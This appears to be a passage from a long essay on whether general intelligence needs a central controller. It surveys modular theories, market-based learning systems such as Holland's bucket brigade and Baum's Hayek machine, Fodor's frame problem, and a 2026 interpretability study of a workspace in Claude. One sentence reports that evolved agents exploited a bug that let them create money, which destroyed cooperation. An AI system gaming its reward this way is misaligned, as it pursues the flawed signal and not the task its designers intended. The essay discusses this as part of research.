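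The success of deep learning has since undercut views that each of them held. Hanson admired Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Today's leading systems learn from data and don't need it. Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human's. But the modern boom began when researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips, and it has used ever more computing power. Hanson's 2011 remark that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" describes this rather well.

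It is harder to say who was right about modules, and people who have gone back over the debate disagree. Developers of a language model train one fairly uniform network, mostly to predict text, and it learns both translation and programming without a separate part being built for each. This should have surprised anyone who expected engineers to build each skill separately. Yudkowsky later claimed it as a point in his favour, but it's hard to find a clear prediction in the debate that a simple architecture would generalise so widely. The networks also absorb an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that stored content matters more than design. As with Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, deep learning is strong evidence against building the specialised parts by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a capable mind contains them.

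### Services and islands

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the AI industry in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictures general AI as a growing set of services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit board, with limited time and resources. The set is general because some services develop new ones by gathering data, training a model and testing it. No single system has to do everything or have long-term goals of its own.

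Drexler separated learning from doing, so a service could be narrow even if a very general process trained it, as with AlphaGo. Critics doubted that separate services would last, since a single system that carries what it learns from one task to the next might outperform a chain of services that hand work to each other. Drexler didn't deny that people could build such a system, but he argued that they could get the same benefits without it.

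Kilov (2026) makes a more radical proposal in *Emergence is Overrated*, a reply to a 2025 paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They hold that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law in physics, a single idea that covers gravity, light and sound. They think a vast collection of separate calculators would not be intelligent, however many problems it could solve.

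Kilov replies that most human expertise would fail this test. In one experiment he cites, people read about a general who splits his army so that small groups can converge on a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is the same, with weak rays converging from several sides, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary changes in the rules.

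Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have met so many variations before. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", a machine made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

Some of his evidence points the other way. In another version of the tumour experiment, everyone solved the problem once they were told to use the story. They could apply the analogy but lacked a way of finding it among everything else they knew. A collection of millions of specialised modules would have the same difficulty finding the right one.

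Kilov's account of creativity also involves a search. He cites research suggesting that scientists and artists produce many ideas without knowing which are good, and that selection then picks out the good ones. On this account, a few people will have several great successes by luck. He compares them to people who get at least 15 heads in 20 coin flips, and says a group of ten thousand would include about ten of them. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his argument.

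### How a collection could learn something new

The main objection to all these models is that a fixed set of modules has nothing that learns a new kind of task. The bridge expert may adapt slowly, but she can learn chess, accountancy or Portuguese, and she wasn't born with a module for any of them. Each expertise may be narrow while the ability to acquire expertise is broad. Kilov's evidence is mostly about the first, and the compact hypothesis is about the second. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a different complaint, that some thinking needs access to everything a person believes.)

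Hanson replies that new tasks need new combinations more often than new parts. A hundred modules can be arranged in about nine billion chains of five, so it is plausible that some chain will suit a new task, but someone or something has to find it. That search is as hopeless as it is for the single-lamp lock unless partial success is visible or other people have already found a good chain to copy.

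Tooby and Cosmides eventually accepted that humans have an "improvisational" intelligence that copes with novelty. They proposed that it comes from bundling many specialised parts and adding others that track when and where a piece of information holds true. Drexler proposes handling new tasks with a service that develops other services.

All these replies add a search, a bookkeeping system or a training process to the fixed set of modules. Whether that concedes the compact hypothesis depends on how much of the optimisation the addition supplies. Suppose a new task requires hitting a target of one in a million, or about 20 bits. If the existing modules are good enough that one combination in a thousand will do, the search only has to supply about ten bits, because the modules already supply the other ten. If the modules are poor, the search has to supply nearly all 20, and it would be fair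 to call it a general engine.

Minsky would have disputed that learning is a single ability. He distinguished several kinds, including storing separate examples, finding one description that covers many examples, and building an analogy between two ways of representing something. If he was right, the ability to learn is a collection of specialised parts. Deep learning makes this harder to believe, because much the same training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, has produced networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and write programs.

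## The case that competition among parts can replace a controller

A large set of modules is of little use without some way to select which ones act. A controller could select them, but then its own skill in choosing would need explaining. The third view is that competition among the modules can make the selection. Modules that contribute to good results gain influence and the rest lose it, and no part of the system has to understand why.

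Defenders of this view draw on the older ideas that thinking works by trial and error, and that prices can coordinate people who know nothing about one another's business.

### Trial and error in thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every genuine gain in knowledge rests on "blind variation and selective retention". A thinker produces candidate ideas without knowing which are good, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass. Much of this happens silently, in what Campbell called thought trials.

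The word "blind" caused a lot of the later argument. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he once took it to mean "random", which Campbell had never done. For example, stepping through every combination of settings on a row of switches in order is blind but not random.

Simonton now scores how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the person was to think of it straight away, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. An idea with values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.045, so it counts as almost entirely blind even though the person had an informed hunch that it would work.

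One objection is that people solving a practical problem usually have some idea of what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web page that builds on Campbell's later work, replies that these ideas came from earlier trial and error. That reply makes the theory hard to refute. Gary Cziko, a supporter, grants in *Without Miracles* that the theory may be true by definition when put this way, but he thinks it can also be stated in a form that evidence could contradict.

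Even if Campbell was right about where knowledge comes from, a mind might still need a controller to use it. An argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett bears more directly on the controller. *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. Valéry thought that genius lies mostly in the choosing.

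The law of effect is the principle that animals repeat actions that have brought rewards. Dennett extended it to actions that an animal tries out only in its head, where an "inner environment" shaped by earlier selection tests them. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees* (2025), Dennett later defended the claim that all adaptive improvement ultimately depends on a generate-and-test process. The explanation is attractive because it needs no homunculus, since an unintelligent generator and a simple test can together produce a clever result.

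But if Valéry was right about the choosing, most of the cleverness is in the test. Dennett answers that earlier selection produced the test too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem for a system with thousands of parts.

### Prices as messages

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. Each person knows a little about local conditions, such as which ship has room for more cargo, and much of this knowledge would be out of date before a planner could collect it.

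In Hayek's example, when a source of tin disappears, its users need to know only that the price has gone up, not what happened or where. Suppose three factories each use ten tonnes a month, and a mine closure cuts the supply by ten tonnes. Replacing tin with another metal would cost the first factory an extra £50 a tonne, the second £200 and the third £900. Once the price of tin rises by slightly more than £50 a tonne, the first factory switches, leaving enough for the other two. The factory that could replace tin most cheaply has given it up, though nobody compared the three. A planner would have had to ask each factory about its costs, and each would have had a reason to exaggerate.

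Each factory in this example has information about its own costs and is affected immediately by its own decision. Modules in a mind may have neither advantage. A module that acts early in a long task might get nothing until the task is over, by which time many other modules have also acted.

### The bucket brigade

In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), the computer scientist John Holland described a payment system he designed for programs whose modules are simple rules that respond to messages by posting other messages. Each rule has a "strength", a number that serves both as its money and as an estimate of its usefulness. When several rules could act, each bids a fraction of its strength, and rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages made its action possible. When a reward arrives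 from outside, the rules active at that moment share it.

In a simple example, three rules always act in the same order. Each starts at strength zero and bids 10% of its strength. The last rule receives a reward of 100 at the end of every pass.

| | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
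| In the long run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the first pass, no rule has anything to bid. On the second pass, the third rule bids 10 and pays it to the second rule. On the third pass, the second rule pays 1 to the first and receives 19 from the third.

The third rule stops gaining strength at 1,000, when its bid equals the reward. It then pays the second rule 100 per pass, so the second rule's strength also tends towards 1,000, and so does the first's. Grefenstette (1988) proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that all the rules in a chain of any length have equal strength once the payments balance.

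The first rule therefore gets its share of the reward without an overseer, even though it never receives reward directly from the outside world. The program doesn't need to keep a record of which rules acted earlier in the sequence.

Holland also considered rules that might collect payments without contributing. A "parasite" might post the message that a well-paid rule responds to, without creating the situation in which that rule can act. The parasite pays its bid every time and often gets nothing back, so it eventually becomes too weak to compete.

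Holland's method is less unusual than its economic language suggests. Bull notes in *Learning Classifier Systems* that the payments are a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which a program corrects each estimate using the next one. A single program with no internal market can do much the same calculation.

### Long chains and freeloaders

The bucket brigade is slow when chains are long, because each pass moves credit back by only one step. In the example, the third rule's strength exceeds 500 on the seventh pass and the first rule's on the twenty-seventh. In a chain of a hundred rules, the first would receive nothing until the hundredth pass and would take about a thousand passes to reach 500.

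Holland's solution was a rule that stays active for the whole of a plan, such as going home. It is active both when the plan starts and when the reward arrives, so it can pass credit for the reward to the rule that starts the plan the next time the plan runs. This rule resembles one of Minsky's small managers, except that it doesn't have to control the other rules.

A second problem is that a rule can gain strength by leading to the wrong position. Grefenstette built a small test in which one rule could finish the task from two positions, with a reward of 1,000 from one and nothing from the other. A rule that led to the bad position still received strength from the finishing rule, which had built it up through successes from the good position. After 1,000 runs this useless rule had a strength of 644, while a competitor that led to a guaranteed reward of 300 had a strength of 300. The system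 therefore tended to choose the useless rule, and its average reward was 526, when the best possible was 650.

Grefenstette compared this with "profit-sharing", which records the rules used in each run and adjusts their strengths according to the final reward. With profit-sharing, the useless rule's strength fell to 4 and the average reward rose to 628. On a harder task of eight steps, with a maximum reward of 1,000, profit-sharing averaged 632 and the bucket brigade 468, while random choices earned 250. Profit-sharing does a little of the central bookkeeping that Holland had wanted to avoid. Grefenstette warned that the method might not work well when many rules act at once, which is the case Holland cared about most.

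The third problem is freeloading. In Holland's system, the rules active at the moment of reward share it, so a rule can gain reward by being active then even if it hinders the task. Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic considered this the basic flaw. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), they write that such systems rarely kept a chain of more than a few rules stable.

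Some of these systems succeeded. Bull describes one that learned to control a simulated gas pipeline with 60 rules after about 1,000 simulated days. But the bidding may have contributed little. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Stewart Wilson found that it didn't improve performance in experiments with a simplified system. His next widely used design had no bidding, and the one after that, which largely replaced it, judged rules by how accurately they predicted rewards.

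### The Hayek machine

Baum kept the bidding but changed the rules of ownership. He indicated his ambitions in the title of his first paper on the subject, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. He named the system Hayek, after the economist.

In Baum and Durdanovic's version, each agent is a short computer program with some money. The agents repeatedly bid to own the whole "world", meaning the puzzle they are working on. Before bidding, each agent simulates its own moves and estimates the value of the result. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and collects any reward and the next owner's payment. An owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

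The system starts with randomly written programs. Agents that become rich enough create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Agents that fall below their starting capital disappear.

One test puzzle was Rush Hour, in which the player slides toy cars around a crowded grid to let a marked car out. In one solution, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the final reward was 13. The first three agents each sold the board for more than they had paid. The agent that won the last two auctions bid slightly too much and lost money on this puzzle, but made money on others.

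Baum and Durdanovic relied on three conditions, which they credit partly to earlier work by Miller and Eric Drexler. Everything belongs to some agent, all sales are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also accept only profitable deals, a new agent can make money only by increasing the total that the world pays to the system. Freeloading is then unprofitable, because a bystander has no claim on the reward.

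Their main test was a simulated stacking problem similar to the one given to Minsky and Papert's robot. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a template, and blocks of the same colours are spread over three other stacks. The system moves one block at a time until it has copied the template and announced that it has finished. A partial copy earns no reward. For 200 blocks in three about equally common colours, there are roughly 10⁹³ possible orders and only one is right, so each correct copy counts as about 309 bits of optimisation.

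The best run solved almost 90% of these 200-block problems. It had over a thousand agents, with hundreds acting in sequence on a single problem, and they had developed three roles without anyone assigning them. Most agents added blocks to the copy, some removed wrong blocks, and a few signalled that the copy was finished. The neural networks and other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried couldn't reliably solve problems with more than about eight blocks.

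However, the 200-block result depended on a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are correct from the bottom up. This function makes partial success visible, as the shared dial does for the lock. Without it, the agents evolved a rough substitute and solved problems of about 50 blocks. After the researchers added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, the agents consistently evolved the exact function. But it took a lot of computation to run, and after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

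The researchers also helped by starting with one-block problems and making them larger as the system improved, which let it find its first rewards by chance. The agents could preview the exact result of their moves, which is rarely possible outside a simulation, and the task is easy for a human programmer. Still, the agents had to develop their own division of labour, and chains of hundreds of steps stayed stable even though the reward came only at the end.

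Hayek did worse on other puzzles. Across separate runs it solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, but no single set of agents solved more than nine. It could get about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube right and then stopped improving. A market can reward a good module only after an agent has come up with it, and the next useful sequence of moves on the cube was too long to find by chance, while shorter pieces of it brought no visible progress.

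The best evidence that the economic rules matter comes from runs in which Baum and Durdanovic broke them. When they chose the winner of each auction by lottery, with odds proportional to the bids, the system never got beyond six blocks, even with the hand-written function. When a bug or a design change let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit it and cooperation disappeared. When a tax took too much money out of the system, only more or less random agents remained.

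Agents with their own incomes are sub-agents, so they can have conflicting interests. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) addresses this mathematically with an auction system. The system has a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour) that coincides with the best solution for the whole. In each auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If one agent values a position at 80 and bids 80, and the next-highest bid is 75, the first agent pays 75. Bidding 80 is its best policy because a lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and might lose the auction.

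The seller gets only 75 for a position worth 80, so earlier agents receive too little credit. Chang and colleagues therefore duplicate each agent. Two identical agents both bid 80, the winner pays 80, and the seller receives the full value. Their result guarantees that the agents have no reason to leave the good equilibrium once they are there, but not that they will learn to reach it.

### Planned firms inside unplanned markets

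The economies that inspired these systems don't use markets at every level. A cleaning company competes for contracts, but it doesn't hold an auction to decide which cleaner does which floor. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". The market compares bids, but somebody has to work out what to bid and then do the job.

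Gwern also points out that large companies now solve planning problems with millions of variables, which were far beyond Soviet planners. Gwern argues that competition survives anyway because a planner can pursue the wrong goal quickly and cleverly. A company may steer by its number of daily users, for example, which is easy to measure but doesn't pay the bills. Bankruptcy is a crude signal, because it gives one bit of information about millions of decisions and can take decades to arrive. But it depends on whether the company really is viable, regardless of what the company says.

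Gwern describes this as two levels of optimisation. A slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, optimises for the real target, while a faster inner process does most of the optimisation using more convenient signals. If the inner process goes wrong, the outer one eventually replaces it.

One of his examples is a 2018 DeepMind system that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each of the 30 players in the population learned from points it earned during the match. Players could collect points and still lose, so an outer process replaced those that lost too often with altered copies of better ones. The copies also inherited altered rules for which events earned points.

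The inner process is faster because it assigns credit better. Gwern cites a comparison on Atari games in which a method that traced rewards back to a network's individual connections needed a third to a tenth as much experience as one that only compared final scores. However, credit assignment within the system can reward the wrong things, whereas the final score is the target itself.

On Gwern's account, competition is still indispensable as a check on systems that plan, but it does little of the planning itself. Even as a check, it is often weak. Gwern observes that companies don't improve the way species do, because a successful company can't make a faithful copy of itself. Bankruptcy removes some of the worst companies without producing many more of the best.

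### What becomes of the controller

Of the three jobs of control, run-time control is the one that competition comes closest to eliminating. No agent in the Hayek machine directs the others. An auction decides which agent acts next, but only by picking the highest bid, and it would work the same way whether the task involved blocks, cars or a Rubik's cube. The knowledge of what to do next is in the agents' bids.

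The system still assigns credit, through thousands of small payments. Each agent deals only with the one before it and the one after it, so no part has to trace the reward through the whole sequence. But the payment rule is itself a designed method of credit assignment, and the design has to be exact. In Baum and Durdanovic's failed runs, occasionally letting a lower bidder win was enough to cause the failure.

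Baum and Durdanovic's agents also can't steal, because the program gives them no way to do it. Human markets rely on courts and police to prevent theft, and the two researchers note that nothing enforces property rights in a natural ecology. Anyone who thinks the brain's modules compete in a similar way therefore has to explain what stops them from taking credit for each other's work.

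## The case that general thought needs access to the whole mind

In the Hayek machine, every agent could inspect the whole puzzle before bidding, but the modules of a mind may have access to less. A module that recognises faces, for example, receives only information about faces. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no arrangement of such modules could think generally, because some thinking may draw on anything a person knows.

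The idea that the mind has separate faculties had a bad name from its association with phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) set out to establish where the idea does and doesn't apply. He thought modules could handle early vision and the parsing of sentences, but not "central" processes such as deciding what to believe or noticing an analogy.

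### Fodor's argument

A module in Fodor's sense is "encapsulated", meaning that it can't use most of what the rest of the mind knows. In a visual illusion, for example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use the measurement. Encapsulation also makes a module fast, since it has little information to search.

Forming a belief is different. Suppose you notice clouds and wonder whether to carry an umbrella, an example Fodor used. The forecast matters, but so might the covered arcade on your route, the spare umbrella at the office, or the theatre with no cloakroom. Nobody could list in advance every fact that might bear on the decision, so a module with only facts about the weather will sometimes lack the deciding fact.

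Some properties that matter to thought depend on several facts together. In his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor pointed out that a forecast of no wind complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. A plan's simplicity depends on everything in it, so a part of the mind that has only some of the plan can't judge how simple the plan is. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists relevance, strength and centrality as further properties of this kind. A belief is central if giving it up would mean revising many others.

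Fodor concluded that modules alone can't explain general reasoning. He also doubted that such reasoning is computation, at least of any kind psychologists know how to describe.

He also made an argument about how each problem reaches the right module. Some evolutionary psychologists, who expect natural selection to produce specialists, have proposed a module for catching people who cheat on a bargain. Before that module can start, something has to recognise that the situation is a bargain. If one part of the mind does this for every kind of situation, it is much less specialised than the modules it serves. If another module does it, we have to ask how that module gets its own input.

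### The frame problem

The difficulty of finding the relevant facts is called the frame problem, a term that originally meant something narrower. In the 1960s, AI researchers wanted to describe actions in formal logic. They could easily write that painting a chair changes its colour, but they also had to write what painting doesn't change, including the chair's shape and unrelated facts such as whether the neighbour's cat is asleep. According to *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005), researchers had more or less solved this version by the end of the 1990s.

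In Fodor's umbrella example, someone who knows a million facts and checks a thousand a second would need about 17 minutes to go through them all, and it may be raining by then. Skipping the irrelevant facts doesn't obviously help, because recognising a fact as irrelevant seems to require checking it. Daniel Dennett illustrated this with an imaginary robot that has to leave a room before a bomb explodes, but is still listing the things it can ignore when the bomb goes off.

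Shanahan and Baars reply that a large store of information isn't an obstacle in itself. A search engine can find every page containing a few given words among billions in a fraction of a second. Sorting the store also helps, but only if you know what to look under, as you do when you look up a name in a telephone directory. Looking under "umbrella" probably wouldn't lead you to the arcade.

The problem is harder because facts are sometimes informative only in pairs. When you decide whether to take an umbrella, for example, the fact that you're going to the theatre matters only if you also know that it has no cloakroom. Checking a million facts one at a time takes a million checks, but they form about 500 billion pairs. Nobody checks all the pairs, and people do make mistakes, such as forgetting that an arcade covers their route and carrying an umbrella for nothing. Fodor's challenge is to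 explain how we get it right as often as we do.

### Replies from defenders of modules

In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of Fodor's reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a process that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would be impossibly slow. Since people do think, he infers that the mind must consist largely or entirely of modules.

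He makes this more plausible by loosening the definition of a module. Following the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, he separates what a module can receive from what it can look up while working. A module could accept a thought on any subject and still be fast if it consults only a small database of its own. Modules can therefore share their outputs freely.

Carruthers also thinks Fodor set the standard too high by comparing thought with science. Scientists have colleagues and libraries, and their work on a problem sometimes spans centuries, while a person deciding whether to take an umbrella has a few seconds and no help. The objection is fair, but people can still combine ideas from very different subjects in a few seconds, and Carruthers needs a mechanism for this.

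His mechanism is language. Suppose one module produces "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another produces "The toy is by the blue wall". The language system can insert "blue" from the second sentence into the first, giving "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". If the person then says this silently, the parts of the mind that understand speech process it like a sentence heard from outside and pass it to all the modules. The modules' responses become new sentences, and the cycle repeats.

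This explains how two thoughts can combine once both are available, but not why these two came up out of the thousands that might have, which was the hard part of the umbrella problem. Carruthers presents his account as a sketch of where to look rather than a working model.

Sperber's answer to the selection problem is that modules compete for energy. At any moment, many more modules could be running than the brain has energy for, and energy tends to go to those whose inputs are likely to have the largest effect for the least effort. No dispatcher is needed, just as nobody has to decide whether a smoke alarm or a burglar alarm in the same room should deal with smoke.

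Smoke alarms work because smoke has a simple physical signature. Recognising a broken promise, which has no such signature, may take most of the intelligence that the module was supposed to supply. Competition between modules can remove the need for a dispatcher, but it doesn't make broken promises easier to recognise.

In later work, Carruthers relied more on simple shortcuts that are usually good enough. For example, you could look out of the window and take an umbrella if most people in the street have one, without knowing anything about the weather. Rules like this shrink the problem, because a mind that accepts a decent answer can stop searching early. But they don't explain how the mind picks a suitable rule. Copying the people in the street is a poor guide if they all came from the station and you are going to the arcade.

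Fodor and Carruthers both assume that only an encapsulated process can be fast enough. Large language models are evidence against this. In many of them, every learned connection helps produce every word, and the model can use anything earlier in the text. This doesn't make them impossibly slow, because the calculations run in parallel and no step goes through the stored facts one by one. Carruthers dismissed neural networks as good mainly for recognising patterns, a view that was more plausible when he wrote.

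The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald took a middle view in 2005, arguing that people have both specialised modules and general mechanisms that work on the modules' output. The most important general mechanisms are the executive functions of working memory, which hold and manipulate a few pieces of information. For example, modules might register that a branch is long and a fruit is out of reach, and a general mechanism would then work out that the branch could knock down the fruit. On this view, such mechanisms persisted because they help with problems that didn't recur often enough for selection to build a module for each.

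Some regions of the brain are active in many different hard tasks, as the theory suggests. But saying that working memory manipulates information comes close to explaining thought by a little man in the head who does the thinking. Chiappe and MacDonald's view needs an account of how the right few pieces of information get into working memory, and the global workspace is the best-developed proposal.

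### How a global workspace shares information

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988. It is best known as a theory of consciousness, but the way it shares information can be judged separately. The workspace descends from the blackboard systems whose builders had trouble controlling what went on the board.

Many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to put their contributions on a shared channel that has room for very little. The channel broadcasts whatever gets in to every process. Those that can use it respond, their responses compete in turn, and a train of thought develops one step at a time even though thousands of processes contribute to it.

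In the umbrella case, "clouds, going out" enters the workspace and reaches every module. Most do not respond. One that stores routes responds with the arcade, and if this response wins the next round, the modules that plan the journey receive it and leave the umbrella out of the plan. No other part of the system has to search the stored routes, because the module that holds them checks them against the broadcast.

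Shanahan and Baars think Fodor went wrong by imagining a single central process that fetches facts one after another. Suppose an inkblot resembles an elephant. A central process would have to check whether it is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds when one appears. Steven Pinker, whose earlier book was Fodor's main target, makes a related complaint in *So How Does the Mind Work?*. He writes that he had called the mind a computational system but had not said it had the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step computer of mathematical theory.

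Analogies are the hardest case, because the useful memory may come from a subject that seems unrelated to the problem. Shanahan and Baars describe a program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called, few are chosen". It compares the problem with everything in memory using a quick, crude test, then carefully compares it with the few memories that pass. Suppose there are a million memories, and the crude test takes one unit of computation while the careful comparison takes a thousand. Comparing everything carefully would take a billion units. If a hundred memories pass the crude test, the two stages together take 1.1 million.

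A crude test will also reject useful memories that look irrelevant on the surface. This may be why so few people in the tumour experiment thought of the general's story unprompted. The saving isn't guaranteed either. For another program of this type, ARCS, the worst-case amount of computation on a serial computer rises with the square of the number of memories. Shanahan and Baars admit that this is worrying, and that ARCS's good results in practice came from fairly small collections of memories.

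A workspace gives general thought less access to the mind's contents than Fodor said it needs. Any module's content can enter the workspace, and every module receives what enters, but no part of the mind ever has all the contents at once. The mind would have to judge the simplicity of a large theory bit by bit, over many broadcasts. That is slow and unreliable, but people are also slow and unreliable at judging large theories.

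### Whether the competition is a controller

Something in a workspace decides what all the modules receive next, so it does at least part of a run-time controller's job.

Shanahan and Baars mention one simple way to build it. Each process scores its own contribution for relevance, and a central step admits the one with the highest score. If the route memory scores the arcade at 0.7, hunger scores lunch at 0.3 and the weather module scores the clouds at 0.4, the central step admits the arcade. Like the auction in the Hayek machine, this step only compares numbers.

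Even this step may be unnecessary. If each process suppresses its rivals in proportion to its own activity, the strongest will silence the others without anything comparing them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that applies to the brain, describe something similar in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They write that when a stimulus gets through, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely about a quarter of a second later, which they call "ignition". A weaker stimulus causes only local activity that dies away.

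The system's skill therefore depends mostly on how well modules score their own contributions. The broadcast helps with this, because a module that has received "clouds, going out" can judge its relevance to that without guessing what the rest of the mind is doing. But a module that always gave itself the top score would fill the workspace with its own contributions. In the Hayek machine, an agent that overbids loses money. The workspace design has no such penalty built in, so evolution or learning has to calibrate the scores, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

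Dehaene and Naccache also think that a system that routes information flexibly must monitor itself, by detecting its errors and estimating whether its current state will lead to its goal. Further modules that respond to the broadcasts could do this monitoring, but it is closer to what people usually mean by an executive than a bare competition is.

### A workspace that emerged in training

For most of the theory's history, its evidence came from brain scans and recordings, and computer versions had a workspace because their designers had built one in. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar structure in language models that nobody had designed to have one (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

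A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network reads this list and adds to it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which patterns in the numbers the model is in a position to put into words. They measured how a small change to the list at one layer affects the lists at the final layer, from which the model picks its words:

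J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the final layer for the same token or a later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Multiplying a list by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activity in that list tends to make the model say, now or later. At any moment only a few of the corresponding patterns are strongly active, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations they can form the "J-space".

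So far this identifies only what the model could say. To test whether the model also reasons with these patterns, the researchers changed them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in the J-space at the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 such questions.

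The same information also exists outside the J-space, so the researchers used another method to find the model's representation of the unspoken step and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the part outside. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part changed the answer in 6% of cases.

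A workspace should make one piece of content available for many uses. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" the same way for every question, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or in a form the method doesn't detect.

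Routine work didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the most active J-space patterns across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests or judging whether a text was positive. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then use the written text for some of what it otherwise did in the J-space.

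The structure also fits the theory fairly well. J-space content appears about a third of the way through the network, and the choice of the next word replaces it near the end. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activity. About 25 patterns are active at once, but many of them are facets of one idea, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. Later layers amplify these patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones. Of the components that carry information between tokens in these layers, 1% specialise in relaying the patterns. Disabling these components cut the rate at which the model could report a planted concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components had no such effect.

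The researchers also found something like ignition. When they fed in a blend of two country names, activity in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about the layer where the workspace begins, it settled on one country or the other.

Training produced this structure without anyone designing it, and it was already present in a version of the model trained only to predict text. That is good evidence that a shared channel is useful for flexible reasoning. It supports Fodor's view that such reasoning needs wide access to information, and counts against his suspicion that computation can't provide that access.

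Gurnee and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence about modules. They don't show that the rest of the network consists of separate, encapsulated specialists, and a workspace without modules would be a different design from the one Baars proposed. A single pass through the network also has no loops, whereas in the brain, loops of activity sustain the broadcast. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects outside opinions, but Dehaene and Naccache, who call the result a landmark, were judging a result that supports their own theory. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but others still need to repeat the full set of experiments.

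Gurnee and colleagues have not yet found the mechanism that puts content into the J-space, but the task influences what gets in. When the model only has to break lines at the right width, it tracks the number of characters without any number appearing in the J-space. If someone asks for the count, the number appears. The mechanism could be a few components that select content for the whole network, which would effectively be a controller, or a competition spread across thousands of components.

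## Whether a powerful optimiser must contain a search

A network could behave the same way whether a few components select content for the whole network or the selection happens through competition among thousands of components. Whether this difference matters depends on what we mean by an optimiser. If an optimiser is defined only by what it does, many optimisers have nothing in charge. Another definition requires an inner search, a computation that generates options, scores them against a goal and picks one. So two people could agree on every fact about an ant colony and still disagree about whether it is an optimiser.

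### Behaviour and mechanism

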